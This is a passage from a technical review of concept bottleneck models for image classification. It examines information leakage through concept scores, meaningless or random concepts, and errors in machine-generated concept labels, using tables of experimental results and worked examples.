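The researchers tested the measures on pairs of models that were indistinguishable by accuracy. In one pair, trained on pictures of simple coloured solids, both models had 100% concept accuracy and 100% label accuracy, but their concept-supervision weights were 0.1 and 0.01. When the researchers replaced every concept score with its true value, the model with the smaller weight was 67 percentage points less accurate than a label predictor trained on true concepts, while the other model lost no accuracy. Both leakage measures were higher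 for the worse model in this pair and in two others. The oracle impurity score varied too much between repeated runs to distinguish the models, because each run trains new networks.

### Why leakage looks low on the bird photographs

The formula subtracts the information that the true concept carries about the class label, so the result depends on what counts as the true concept. Suppose species A has a white throat and species B does not. With class-level concept labels, the concept is "present" in every photograph of A and "absent" in every photograph of B, so the concept label alone identifies the species. I(cᵢ; y) is then one bit, and the formula gives a leakage of 0 whatever the score contains.

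Now suppose that image-level labels mark a white throat in 80% of the photographs of A and 20% of those of B. The true concept then contains 0.28 bits of information about the species. A score that always reveals the species now has a leakage of 0.72, compared with 0 under class-level labels.

On CUB, which has 200 species, a single score can still leak, because identifying a species takes 7.6 bits and a yes-or-no label holds at most one. But the 112 class-level labels together already identify the species, so a model has little to gain from encoding extra information in intermediate score values. Low measured leakage on CUB is therefore weak evidence that the scores reflect what is in the picture, since a model that recognises the species and outputs its usual concepts has no leakage by this measure.

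Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran a related test that probably has the same limit. They left some attributes out of the concept list and measured how much a model's internal scores reveal about them beyond what the true concepts reveal. On the bird photographs, the scores removed only 3.8% of the uncertainty about the left-out attributes, but the figure was the same for an ordinary network trained without concepts, which has no bottleneck to keep information out. On MPI3D, a set of robot arm pictures, the figures were 28% for the concept bottleneck model and 35% for the ordinary network.

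### When the concepts can't identify the label

Leakage is easier to see when the true concepts are plainly not enough to predict the label. PartImageNet has 158 classes of object but only 40 concepts, which are coarse parts that many classes share. Alshami and colleagues trained a label predictor on the true concepts and found that it reached only about 12% accuracy. They then compared three models that pass yes-or-no values to the label predictor with three that pass graded scores or vectors:

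| Images | Concepts per class | Yes-or-no values | Graded scores or vectors | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.56 | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 0.25 | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
| Pascal-Part | 4 | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

On PartImageNet, all six models had a concept accuracy of 98% or 99%. The yes-or-no models classified images about as well as the true concepts allow, while the others were nearly as accurate as a network with no bottleneck. Among these others, the concept embedding model, whose label predictor uses vectors, reached 75%. The other two pass only one number per concept and still reached 71% and 72%.

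Forty scores can easily hold the missing information. An accuracy of 12% is roughly what a model would get if the parts narrowed each picture down to eight classes and it then guessed among them. Three scores, each with two distinguishable levels of "present", have eight combinations, enough to pick out the right class.

On the birds, the yes-or-no models and the models with graded scores or vectors perform almost equally well, because the class-level labels already identify the species. On Pascal-Part, the models with graded scores or vectors lead by at least ten points. Leakage may not explain all of that lead, because the yes-or-no models are also harder to train.

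Alshami and colleagues' other measures are consistent with this. Concept-to-label leakage was close to zero for the yes-or-no models on all three collections. It was higher for the other models, especially on the two collections of object parts. The yes-or-no models also had higher purity on all three collections, though even their purity was lower on the object parts, a drop that the researchers attribute to the part labels themselves.

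Almudévar and colleagues found an even larger gap on MPI3D, where the label was the shape of the object and the concepts were other properties of the scene. Every model predicted the concepts with 100% accuracy. The standard concept bottleneck model named the shape correctly 99.9% of the time, while the models with yes-or-no values did so 24.2% of the time.

They attribute the gap to the training objective. Each score must predict its concept, but the loss doesn't prevent it from containing other information. In the extreme case, a single score could encode the whole image and still satisfy the concept loss. The standard model's scores even contained some information about the object's vertical position, which had no bearing on the label.

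In the two models that use yes-or-no concept values, only the conversion to yes or no kept this information from the label predictor. The graded scores before conversion still removed 28% of the uncertainty about what the concept list left out in one model and 24% in the other, compared with 28% in the standard model. An interface that shows people the underlying probabilities would therefore still show them scores that carry this information.

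### What encourages leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* tests four causes of leakage on artificial datasets, including a short concept list. When the researchers removed about a third of the concepts, leakage rose in eight of nine comparisons.

Weak concept supervision also causes leakage. Leakage fell as the concept-supervision weight λ rose, but it levelled off above zero, and very high weights made the label hard to learn. Models with unbounded scores leaked more than models whose scores were probabilities, and raising λ reduced their leakage less.

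The least obvious cause is a label predictor that is too simple. Suppose the label is "yes" when a bird has exactly one of two features, a white throat or a hooked bill. No linear layer can work this out from true yes-or-no values. But it can do so from shaded scores that are all on the correct side of 0.5:

| White throat | Hooked bill | Throat score | Bill score | Sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
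| Yes | No | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.40 | Yes |
| No | Yes | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.40 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | No |
| No | No | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | No |

A threshold of 1.25 on the sum gives the right label every time. The concept predictor has computed what the label predictor could not, and encoded the result in the exact values of the concept scores. In seven of nine experimental comparisons, leakage was greater when a linear layer could not compute the labels from the concepts. Developers often choose a linear label predictor because its weights are easy to read, but this choice can make the scores it weights harder to interpret.

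Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, shuffled the concept labels among the training images and retrained several models on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. A picture of an apple might now have the labels of a truck. A model with yes-or-no concept values fell to 1% accuracy, which is chance. Oikarinen and colleagues' design, which uses graded scores, still reached 65.3%, about the same as with the real labels.

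The yes-or-no model fails because learning from shuffled labels doesn't train it to mark a concept differently from one picture to the next. Graded scores still vary slightly with the image, and Oikarinen and colleagues' design standardises them before fitting the label predictor, which enlarges small variations. With 892 concepts, even arbitrary summaries of a good network's features can identify the object.

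The test shows that the label accuracy of published models of this kind is no evidence that their concepts have the right meaning. It doesn't show that these models use meaningless concepts, because Park had to switch off a filter that would otherwise have removed every concept as badly learned.

### Does the information go around the scores or through them?

In these examples, the concept scores themselves carry the extra information. Other models have a bypass, a route from the image to the label that avoids the scores. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' optional second predictor is an obvious bypass because it uses the network's activations directly. The vectors in a concept embedding model are a less visible one. The label predictor may receive very different vectors for two photographs that both get a probability of 0.9 for "white throat".

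Saralajew and colleagues looked for a bypass by training a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the species from a trained model's concept scores. If the model is much more accurate than the probe, it must be using information that the scores don't contain or that a linear classifier can't extract from them. They repeated the test with the scores converted to yes-or-no answers, and with the concept embedding model's vectors.

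| Concept labels used in training | Model | Model's own accuracy | Probe on graded scores | Probe on yes-or-no answers | Probe on vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-level | Concept embedding model | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Class-level | Jointly trained concept bottleneck model | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
| Image-level | Concept embedding model | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
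| Image-level | Jointly trained concept bottleneck model | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |

With image-level labels, the concept embedding model is 15 points more accurate than the probe on its concept scores. A probe on its vectors recovers all of that difference, so the vectors contain the information missing from the scores. With class-level labels, the gap between the model and the probe on its scores is only 7 points.

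The jointly trained concept bottleneck model also has a gap, of 1 to 4 points, although its design lets no information bypass the concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that part of this gap arises because the model's label predictor was trained together with the rest of the network, while the probe was trained afterwards. So a gap of 15 points is good evidence of a bypass, but a gap of a few points is not.

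Stronger concept supervision doesn't prevent leakage in concept embedding models, because it applies to the concept probabilities, while the label predictor uses the concept vectors. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* reports substantial leakage in these models at every setting it examined, and more supervision usually increased the leakage between concepts.

### How far should the concepts alone go?

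To judge how much species information is too much, Saralajew and colleagues gave classifiers only the workers' image-level labels for the 112 concepts. The best classifier, a small neural network, correctly identified 37.5% of the birds. The classifiers did worse when given only the workers' most confident judgements, because this removed too much information. The class-level labels for the same concepts are enough to identify every species perfectly.

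The probe on the jointly trained model's yes-or-no answers reached 52.1% with image-level labels, well above 37.5%, even though such answers lack the gradations that could carry other information. The workers disagreed over near-synonyms, whereas a trained concept predictor answers consistently, so its answers could be a better guide to the species than the labels it learned from. The result therefore doesn't necessarily show that the model passes other information through its concept answers.

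The species shortcut is the more worrying explanation. This model's concept accuracy was about 80%, so it disagreed with the worker on roughly 22 of the 112 concepts per photograph. If those disagreements vary with the species, they help to identify it. On PartImageNet, the yes-or-no answers were 98% correct, which left little room for informative errors.

The experiment can't separate these explanations, and Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as the middle of a plausible range, not an upper limit. But it does weaken the common assumption that yes-or-no values prevent leakage. Such values remove the gradations in the concept scores, but they still reveal the species if the concept predictor used it to decide which concepts to mark as present.

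### Which design choices let the species in?

Saralajew and colleagues next varied the design of the concept predictor and measured how well a probe could identify the species from its scores. They changed the network so that each of its features could draw on only a small square patch of the picture. All of these models used class-level labels:

| Patch available to each feature | Trained to predict | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
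|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | Concepts | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | Concepts | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | Concepts | 76.2% | 16% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts and species | 70.6% | 55% |

The researchers conclude that most of the species information in the scores comes from outside a local patch. They acknowledge that swapping networks may change more than the patch size.

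A perfect set of class-level concepts would identify every species, so a model that predicts those concepts less accurately will contain less information about the species, whether or not it was leaking. Concept accuracy fell at every step, so the drop from 72% to 16% reflects both reduced access to irrelevant cues and worse concept prediction. The 43% and the 37.5% that the workers' labels support are also not directly comparable, because they come from different kinds of labels. When the researchers trained the 33-pixel model on image-level labels, the probe reached only 25%.

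The last row of the table is stronger evidence. The network and patch size are the same as in the second row, but the model was also trained to predict the species. The probe's accuracy rose from 43% to 55% while concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%, which is worse than answering "absent" every time. Better concept detection therefore can't explain the probe's higher accuracy. The label loss made the scores more informative about the species, even though they became less accurate for the concepts.

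Species information may also enter through the overall strength of the scores. In a standard model, a raw concept score is

score = (length of the image's feature vector) × (length of the concept's weight vector) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. A longer feature vector makes all of an image's scores more extreme at once, whatever concepts the image shows. When Saralajew and colleagues fixed both lengths at 1, concept accuracy barely changed (82.8% to 81.6%), but species accuracy collapsed from 39.8% to 3.4%. They infer that length carries information about the species.

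That may be right, but fixing the lengths also limits raw scores to between −1 and 1, and therefore probabilities to between 0.27 and 0.73, which could make the species harder to learn. The models in the table also ignore length, and the first still supported 72% accuracy, so length is at most one of several ways the scores can carry other information.

### What leakage does to the meaning of a weight

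When a concept's score leaks other information, its weight still describes the model's arithmetic correctly but no longer measures how much the named concept matters. In the example of the two white-throated species, A has a throat score of 0.95 and B has 0.75. The label predictor can give the right species a probability of 98% by making the throat's weight 40 higher for A than for B and setting the constants so that both species are equally likely at a score of 0.85. If the species really differed in throat colour and the scores were 1 and 0, a weight difference of 8 would give the same confidence. The weight difference is therefore five times larger when throat colour doesn't distinguish the species at all.

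Standardising the scores removes this clue. The leaking score has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the clean one has 0.5, so both weight differences become 4. This correctly shows that the label depends equally on the score in both models, but it hides that only one model uses the colour of the throat. Standardising also weakens the protection that a penalty on large weights provides. The penalty discourages a model from exploiting small variations in a score, but standardising enlarges those variations, so the model can exploit them with smaller weights.

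This kind of error can also pass the other checks. The explanation ranks "white throat" first, the concept accuracy is perfect, and a reader who looks at the picture finds a white throat. The explanation would count as a success under the existence score. But the reader would be wrong to conclude that the model chose A over B because of the white throat.

A bypass instead makes the weights incomplete. In a post-hoc model with a second predictor, the concept weights correctly describe what the concepts add, but the list of contributions leaves out what the second predictor adds. In a concept embedding model, a concept doesn't have a single weight for each class. The version Alshami and colleagues tested represents each concept by 16 numbers, and the label predictor weights each number separately. The concept's contribution can therefore change from one photograph to another while its displayed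 probability stays at 0.9.

Developers can check for both problems with the methods that Saralajew and colleagues used. If a probe on the displayed scores is much less accurate than the model, that suggests the model bypasses those scores. If accuracy drops further when the scores are converted to yes or no, that suggests their exact values carry extra information. On the bird photographs with class-level labels, the jointly trained model loses less than one point of accuracy from the conversion. The exact values seem to add almost nothing there, because the yes-or-no answers already describe the species.

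## Why do models built without concept labels misread concepts?

Models built without human concept labels for the task's images learn each concept either from a separate collection of pictures or from the output of another model, such as CLIP. The typical faults, according to Schmalwasser and colleagues, are that the separate pictures may look different from the task's images and that the other model may make consistent mistakes. Neither fault necessarily lowers label accuracy, because a model can classify well even when its concepts are meaningless.

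### Meaningless concepts can carry the whole image

Suppose a frozen network describes each photograph by two features, a₁ and a₂, and scores species A as 3a₁ − a₂. Now build two concept scores with arbitrary coefficients and give them names:

"white throat" = 2a₁ + a₂

"hooked bill" = a₁ − a₂

Anyone with both scores can recover the features, since a₁ = (throat + bill) / 3 and a₂ = (throat − 2 × bill) / 3. Substituting these into the species score gives 0.67 × throat + 1.67 × bill. A label predictor with those weights reproduces the network's original predictions exactly. Its explanations would cite the bill and the throat, although the two scores have nothing to do with either.

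Schmalwasser and colleagues give a general version of this construction. A real network may have hundreds of features, but they often vary together, so a smaller set of m numbers, z, can determine them all. If the relationship is linear, the features are a = Uz for some fixed matrix U. A random concept layer multiplies a by a matrix P with K random rows, one per "concept", and may then apply a reversible function σ. When K is at least m, the label predictor can recover the features from the concept scores c:

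a = U (PU)⁺ σ⁻¹(c)

Here σ⁻¹ undoes σ, and the pseudoinverse (PU)⁺ undoes multiplication by PU. Applying the network's original final layer to a then gives the original prediction. If σ leaves the scores unchanged, all these steps combine into one linear layer, and most label predictors are linear layers. Training can therefore find this solution without anyone intending it.

Srivastava and colleagues had earlier proved a related result that doesn't assume the features vary together. With K random concepts and d features, the average squared error in imitating a linear classifier is at most

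λₘₐₓ (1 − K/d) ‖w‖²

where w holds the classifier's weights and λₘₐₓ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The limit falls in a straight line and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as features. For 112 concepts and 512 features, it is still 78% of its starting value, so this theorem alone wouldn't explain good results with a short concept list. The construction above needs only m concepts, which may be far fewer than 512. If the features lie on a curved surface instead of a flat one, a modest number of random concepts can still preserve the distances between images, but the label predictor may have to be non-linear to use them.

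Experimental results are consistent with the theory. Schmalwasser and colleagues froze random concept layers of different sizes and trained only the label predictor. On CIFAR-100, as the layers grew, the predictor's accuracy approached that of the same network without a bottleneck, and a separate decoder reconstructed the features with less error. Models with named concepts, learned from annotated pictures or from vision-language models, were only marginally more accurate than models with the same number of random concepts. The researchers found the same pattern on the bird photographs and two other datasets. As with Park's shuffled labels, label accuracy can't show whether the named concepts were meaningful.

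In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) built models with a linear concept predictor and a linear label predictor, but replaced the usual concepts with random strings, such as "hboxpfschan", or with words from an article on Roman law. Both versions correctly classified more than 85% of the images in ImageNet100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. Tapli and colleagues argue that the model ignores the concepts because two linear layers collapse into one. This is true when there are enough concepts, and they used 2,500 random strings, more than the 2,048 features of a standard ResNet-50. A short list of concepts can still limit the information that reaches the label predictor.

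They then added a non-linear step to the concept predictor, which a linear label predictor can't simply undo. Accuracy with the random strings fell by about 25 points. But the same model reached about 85% with relevant concepts, so it still classified roughly 60% of the images correctly with random strings, compared with 1% for guessing. The change makes accuracy more sensitive to the choice of concepts, but accuracy still doesn't show whether the model has learned what they mean.

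### When the concept pictures come from elsewhere

A post-hoc model might learn "beak" from Broden, a collection of annotated everyday images, and then have to detect beaks in close-up photographs of birds. This change in the images, with the concept's meaning unchanged, is called a covariate shift. The direction the model learned for "beak" may no longer identify beaks reliably in the new photographs.

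Schmalwasser and colleagues limit the resulting error with a theorem about models that move from one dataset to another:

error on task images ≤ error on concept images + d/2 + Ω + λ*

The term d measures how different the two collections look to the model. Ω accounts for the limited number of images, and λ* is the lowest combined error that any single concept predictor of this type could achieve on both collections. The researchers treat λ* as negligible because the concept means the same thing in both. This is a strong assumption, because a single direction in the network's features may not detect both stripes on an abstract pattern and stripes on a small object.

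To estimate d, they train a second classifier, a discriminator, to tell from the features which collection an image belongs to. If its error rate is ε, then

d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε)

A discriminator that can only guess has an error rate of 50%, which gives d = 0. An error rate of 10% gives d = 1.6 and adds 0.8 to the limit on the concept error. Perfect separation adds 1, which makes the limit uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. The estimate is therefore more useful as a warning than as a guarantee, but it has the advantage of needing no concept labels for the task's images.

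The researchers tested the method on Elements, a dataset of synthetic objects that differ in shape, colour and texture. They prepared four sets of pictures for learning the same concepts, moved concept predictors between every pair of sets, and compared d with the change in error. The correlation was above 0.9. In a similar test with Broden and the bird photographs, it was above 0.85. These figures may slightly overstate how well the method works, because the pairings include each set matched with itself, where both quantities are close to zero almost by definition. The bird test also has only four pairings, since it uses two collections. Still, a developer choosing among several sources of concept pictures could reasonably start with the one whose pictures the discriminator is worst at telling apart from the task's images.

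### When another model supplies the labels

Surrogate labels avoid the shift in images because the other model labels the task's own images. The concept predictor can still learn some of that model's mistakes.

Schmalwasser and colleagues answer this for a linear concept predictor trained with one of the usual losses. At the end of training, the differences between its scores and the surrogate labels average to zero when multiplied by any one feature. Otherwise, changing the weight on that feature would reduce the loss further. For the same weights to be the best ones for the true labels as well, the mistakes in the surrogate labels must also cancel:

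average of (surrogate label − true label) × feature = 0, for every feature

Perfect labels satisfy this condition, but so can imperfect ones if their mistakes have no connection with the features.

The researchers give the example of a model that reports a boat whenever it sees water. Suppose 100 photographs include 20 of boats on water, 20 of open water and 60 of dry land. The labelling model marks all 40 water pictures "boat", so it wrongly labels the 20 of open water. If a "water" feature is 1 for water pictures and 0 for the rest, the error multiplied by that feature averages 0.2 across the 100 photographs. The concept predictor learns to score boats from water, and more photographs of the same kind would only reinforce the error.

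Now suppose a quarter of the labels, picked at random, are wrong. Of the 20 boat pictures, 15 are labeled "boat", as are 5 of the 20 open-water pictures and 15 of the 60 land pictures. The predictor does best by giving boat pictures a score of 0.75 and all others 0.25, whether or not they show water. A threshold of 0.5 then classifies every picture correctly.

Strictly speaking, even these random mistakes break the condition. A mistake can only lower a label that should be 1 or raise one that should be 0, so the mistakes are related to any feature that detects boats. The random mistakes push the scores towards the middle but leave them in the right order. The water mistakes do far more harm because they change what the score responds to.

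The way developers query the labelling model can add systematic mistakes. Srivastava and colleagues prompt their object detector, Grounding DINO, only with the concepts that a language model listed for the image's class, and count every other concept as absent. If the list for one species of gull includes "white belly" and the list for another doesn't, every photograph of the second gull gets the label "absent", even if the bird's belly is white. The concept predictor then has to recognise the species to reproduce the labels, just as it does with class-level labels.

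*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a human check of labels from a different detector, queried in the same way. People judged 453 image–concept pairs. Concepts the detector had reported were present 90.7% of the time. Among concepts outside the class's list to which the model gave high scores, 72.9% were also present. This shows that many of the "absent" labels are false, but not that most unlisted concepts are present, because the sample favours concepts likely to be there. Treating unlisted concepts as unknown changed label accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, only from 81.91% to 81.44%, so developers who watched accuracy alone would have had no reason to fix the labels.

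### Replacing the trained label predictor with the true rule

The task in Elements is to name the one object in each picture, such as a red striped square, from 36 classes. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a label predictor on each model's concept scores in the usual way. They also applied a fixed label predictor that uses the true rule, under which an object is a red striped square only if it is red, striped and square. Because the fixed predictor can't adapt to scores that mean something else, it can reveal misread concepts that the trained predictor hides.

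The first four rows below use true concept labels on pictures other than the task's. The other rows use the task's pictures with different labels. DINOv3 supplies labels in the same way as CLIP. Direction similarity is the cosine similarity between a concept's direction in the model and the one learned from true labels on the task's pictures.

| How the model learned its concepts | Direction similarity | Concept accuracy | Trained label predictor | True rule |
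|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own pictures | 0.96 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all sharing the concept | 0.97 | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.57 | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Very different pictures, such as abstract patterns | 0.47 | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.02 | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP labels | 0.05 | 56% | 99% | 54% |
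| DINOv3 labels | 0.05 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO labels | 0.02 | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained label predictor is right 99% or 100% of the time in every row. With Grounding DINO's labels, the true rule is right 4% of the time, barely above the 3% expected from guessing. That model's scores still distinguish the objects, but they don't match the concepts they are named after. If a "square" score happens to be low for squares and high for circles, a trained label predictor gives it a negative weight for squares, while the true rule still treats a high score as meaning "square".

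Random label errors did little damage, as the boat example suggests. The model trained on labels with random errors matched only 75% of those labels, but 98% of the true ones. The model trained on DINOv3's labels matched 85% of its surrogate labels, but 58% of the true ones. A developer without true labels would see only the 75% and 85% figures and would choose the wrong model.

Concept accuracy is misleading here too. Each object has one shape, one colour and one texture. If the 36 classes cover every combination, there are at least ten concepts, and always answering "absent" would be right at least 70% of the time. Concept accuracy in the second row is exactly 70%, yet the true rule works almost perfectly. The scores were probably in the right order but the threshold was in the wrong place, and the true rule depended only on the order.

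Grounding DINO shows the opposite. With ten concepts, 85% accuracy means one or two mistakes per picture, and a single wrong attribute is enough to name the wrong object. Its labels for "triangle" and "blue" were perfect, but it rarely detected some of the other concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute this to its training on natural photographs, which look nothing like geometric shapes on a white background. The 4% figure shows how completely a trained label predictor can mask bad concepts, but because of this difference in images it doesn't indicate how well the detector performs on birds.

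### Do the proposed measures find the bad labels?

For surrogate labels, Schmalwasser and colleagues propose measuring both the size of the mistakes and their correlation with the network's features. They suggest ranking labelling models by the average correlation, with lower values being better. On Elements, the averages were 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so they prefer Grounding DINO. Under the true rule, the order is reversed, with Grounding DINO at 4%, CLIP at 54% and DINOv3 at 78%.

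The three averages differ very little. More seriously, the measure can stay low even when a concept's labels are useless. Suppose a detector never finds squares. Its label is wrong on every picture of a square and right on all the others, so its mistakes correlate with each feature exactly as strongly as the presence of a square does. Most features have little to do with squares, so the average correlation stays low.

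When the researchers flipped 40% of the true labels at random, they found no more significant correlations than expected by chance. This is also puzzling, because such errors always point away from the true value and so should correlate with any feature that detects the concept. Until someone explains this, a low correlation is weak evidence that a set of labels is safe. The measure also requires true concept labels for the task's images, and anyone who has those can check the concept scores directly.

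Direction similarity fails in a different way. It was 0.02 both for the model trained with random label errors, whose concepts were 98% accurate, and for the one trained on Grounding DINO's labels. Very different directions can produce the same scores if some features hardly vary. Suppose one concept direction is (1, 0) and another is (1, 50), but the second feature is always zero. The two directions give identical scores, but their cosine similarity is 0.02. Something similar may have happened here, because the reference directions came from a different training method. In the first four rows of the table, where the training method was the same, low similarity went with poor results under the true rule.

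The true rule is the most informative of these tests, but it applies to a limited range of cases. On the bird photographs, researchers could use a label predictor trained on the true concept values, as in Koh and colleagues' independent training. But with class-level concept labels, a concept predictor that recognises the species would pass this test.

### Machine labels on real photographs

Debole and colleagues tested surrogate labels on three datasets that also have reference labels. Shapes3d consists of computer-drawn objects in coloured rooms, and CelebA of celebrity faces. The third is the bird collection. They kept the original concept lists, so that any disagreement would come from the labels and not from the choice of concepts. LLaVA is a language model that accepts images, and they asked it directly whether each concept was present. The table gives precision and then recall, the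 share of true cases found, both averaged over the possible answers:

| Labelling model | Shapes3d | CelebA | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

Guessing on yes-or-no concepts gives a recall of about 50%, so Grounding DINO was close to guessing on the faces. Debole and colleagues suspect that the models did badly on Shapes3d because its pictures are unlike the models' training data, since the models can surely recognise simple shapes and colours in other pictures.

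Grounding DINO's results on the birds look too good. The workers who annotated the photographs would score roughly 73% for precision and 78% for recall against the same class-level labels, based on the agreement rates in earlier sections. A detector that used only the photograph should not beat them by so much. If Debole and colleagues queried it as Srivastava and colleagues do, with only the concepts that belong to the image's species, the choice of queries produced most of the agreement. For comparison, *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports that a multimodal language model matched the bird labels 74% of the time when it saw one photograph at a time and 69% when it saw a grid of them, though always answering "absent" might do as well.

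A follow-up by Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, measured the concepts that models learn from such labels. It added a set of skin lesion photographs, with seven types of lesion as the concepts and "benign" or "malignant" as the label. Each cell gives the F1 score for the label, then the AUC for the concepts:

| Images | Human concept labels | Yang and colleagues' design | Oikarinen and colleagues' design | Srivastava and colleagues' design |
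|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.99 / 99% | 0.76 / 72% | 0.96 / 72% | 0.49 / 68% |
| CelebA | 0.96 / 93% | 0.98 / 66% | 0.99 / 68% | 0.98 / 62% |
| Birds | 0.69 / 97% | 0.27 / 66% | 0.67 / 45% | 0.60 / 91% |
| Skin lesions | 0.68 / 91% | 0.57 / 57% | 0.51 / 56% | 0.43 / 50% |

On the faces, all three machine-labelled models predict the person's gender better than the human-labelled model does, but they recognise the concepts much worse. On the birds, Oikarinen and colleagues' design predicts the label nearly as well as the human-labelled model, although its concept scores rank photographs slightly worse than chance. That design normally starts from a network already trained to recognise the 200 species. Its 112 concept scores seem to work much like random ones, passing on what the network has learned about the species regardless of which concepts they are named after.

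Models built without concept labels don't always pass on enough information to classify accurately. Yang and colleagues' design scored only 0.27 on the birds, well below the accuracy it had reached with its own, much larger concept list. Debole and colleagues mainly blame the lack of a network trained on birds, but they also suspect that a longer list lets more label information through, even when the concepts don't correspond to anything. The second explanation fits the theory of random concepts, in which the number of scores matters rather than their names.

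The researchers chose the skin lesions as a hard test for vision-language models, and Srivastava and colleagues' design did no better than chance at telling the lesion types apart. An ordinary concept bottleneck model trained on just 340 human-labelled images reached an AUC of 80%. It also beat all three machine-labelled designs on Shapes3d and the faces. It lost only to Srivastava and colleagues' design on the birds, where the detector may have inferred its labels partly from the species.

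## How can reliance and recovery be measured together for each concept?

A concept harms predictions most when a model relies on it heavily and detects it badly. Average accuracy can hide such a concept when the model detects most others well, as happened with the robots' knees in Skirzyński and colleagues' test. With a linear label predictor, an auditor can combine reliance and recovery in one number, the error that a concept adds to a class's score.

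### The error a concept passes on

If the concept predictor made no mistakes, each score sⱼ would equal the true value cⱼ, which is 1 for a present concept and 0 for an absent one. Subtracting the class total that these true values would give from the actual total leaves

error in the total = Σⱼ wⱼ (sⱼ − cⱼ)

where wⱼ is the weight on concept j. That concept therefore passes on wⱼ(sⱼ − cⱼ). Suppose the bird in the earlier example has a hooked bill but no white throat or striped wing:

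| Concept | Weight for A | Score | True value | Contribution | Error passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White throat | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Hooked bill | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Striped wing | −1.5 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The total for species A is 1.75 but should be 0.5, and the three errors add up to the difference of 1.25. When a concept is absent, its whole contribution is error. When a concept is present but the model misses it, the contribution is small but can still add a large error to the total. An explanation that ranks concepts by contribution would list the bill last, even though its error is the second largest.

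The prediction depends only on differences between totals, so the errors should also be calculated for A's lead over its closest rival. Species B had weights of 1.9, −1.5 and −1.0, so the weights on A's lead are 0.1, 2.0 and −0.5. The throat error changes the lead by just 0.09, the bill error by −1.6 and the wing error by −0.05. Together they cut A's lead from 2.0 to 0.44. The false white throat has little effect on the lead because it helps both species almost equally, although it looked like the serious mistake in A's total alone.

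Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, use the absolute value of the same product to decide which concepts to correct first on a misclassified image. For label predictors with several layers, they replace the weight with the gradient, which makes the product an approximation. On birds, skin lesions and everyday objects, ranking concepts this way took fewer corrections to reach the right label than ranking them by weight alone. But they assumed that a concept was present whenever its weight for the correct class was positive, instead of taking the true values from concept labels, so no correction could lower that class's total. Their result shows that the product predicts a correction's effect on the label better than the weight does, but it doesn't show that the model had misdetected those concepts.

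The error passed on can also reveal leakage. In the earlier example of two white-throated species, the throat score was 0.95 for A and 0.75 for B, and its weight was 40 higher for A than for B. The true value is 1 for both, so the throat score passes on an error to A's lead of −2 for birds of species A and −10 for birds of species B, even though the model's concept accuracy is 100% and it always predicts the right species.

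### One row per concept

An auditor can average the size of these errors over many photographs and list the results by concept. In this invented example, each weight is the effect of a concept's score on one species' lead over its closest rival. All scores run from 0 to 1, so the weights are roughly comparable, and each concept is present in half the photographs.

| Concept | Weight (reliance) | AUC (recovery) | Average score if present | Average score if absent | Average error passed on |
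|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black crown | 2.0 | 65% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Grey leg | 1.6 | 99% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Forked tail | 0.5 | 65% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Yellow belly | −1.5 | 99% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Black eye | 0.1 | 99% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The "black crown" row is the most worrying because the model relies on this concept most and barely detects it. The model detects "forked tail" just as badly, but the error is a quarter as large. The tail error could be larger for another pair of species where the tail has more weight, so the auditor should check the species that the model most often confuses.

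"Grey leg" has the second-largest error although its score almost always ranks the photographs correctly. Its scores are squeezed towards the middle, and a label predictor trained on them can learn a larger weight to compensate. This does little harm until someone replaces a 0.6 with a 1. To separate this problem from poor detection, the auditor can replace the true values of 1 and 0 with the concept's average scores for photographs with and without the feature, here 0.6 and 0.4. The error for "grey leg" then nearly disappears, while the error for "black crown" remains large. The same substitution works for scores that aren't probabilities.

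Separate rows for each concept can also hide errors that occur together. A model that mistakes a bird for another species may output that species' whole list of concepts, producing dozens of small errors that all shift the lead in the same direction. The table should therefore include the average error in the whole lead.

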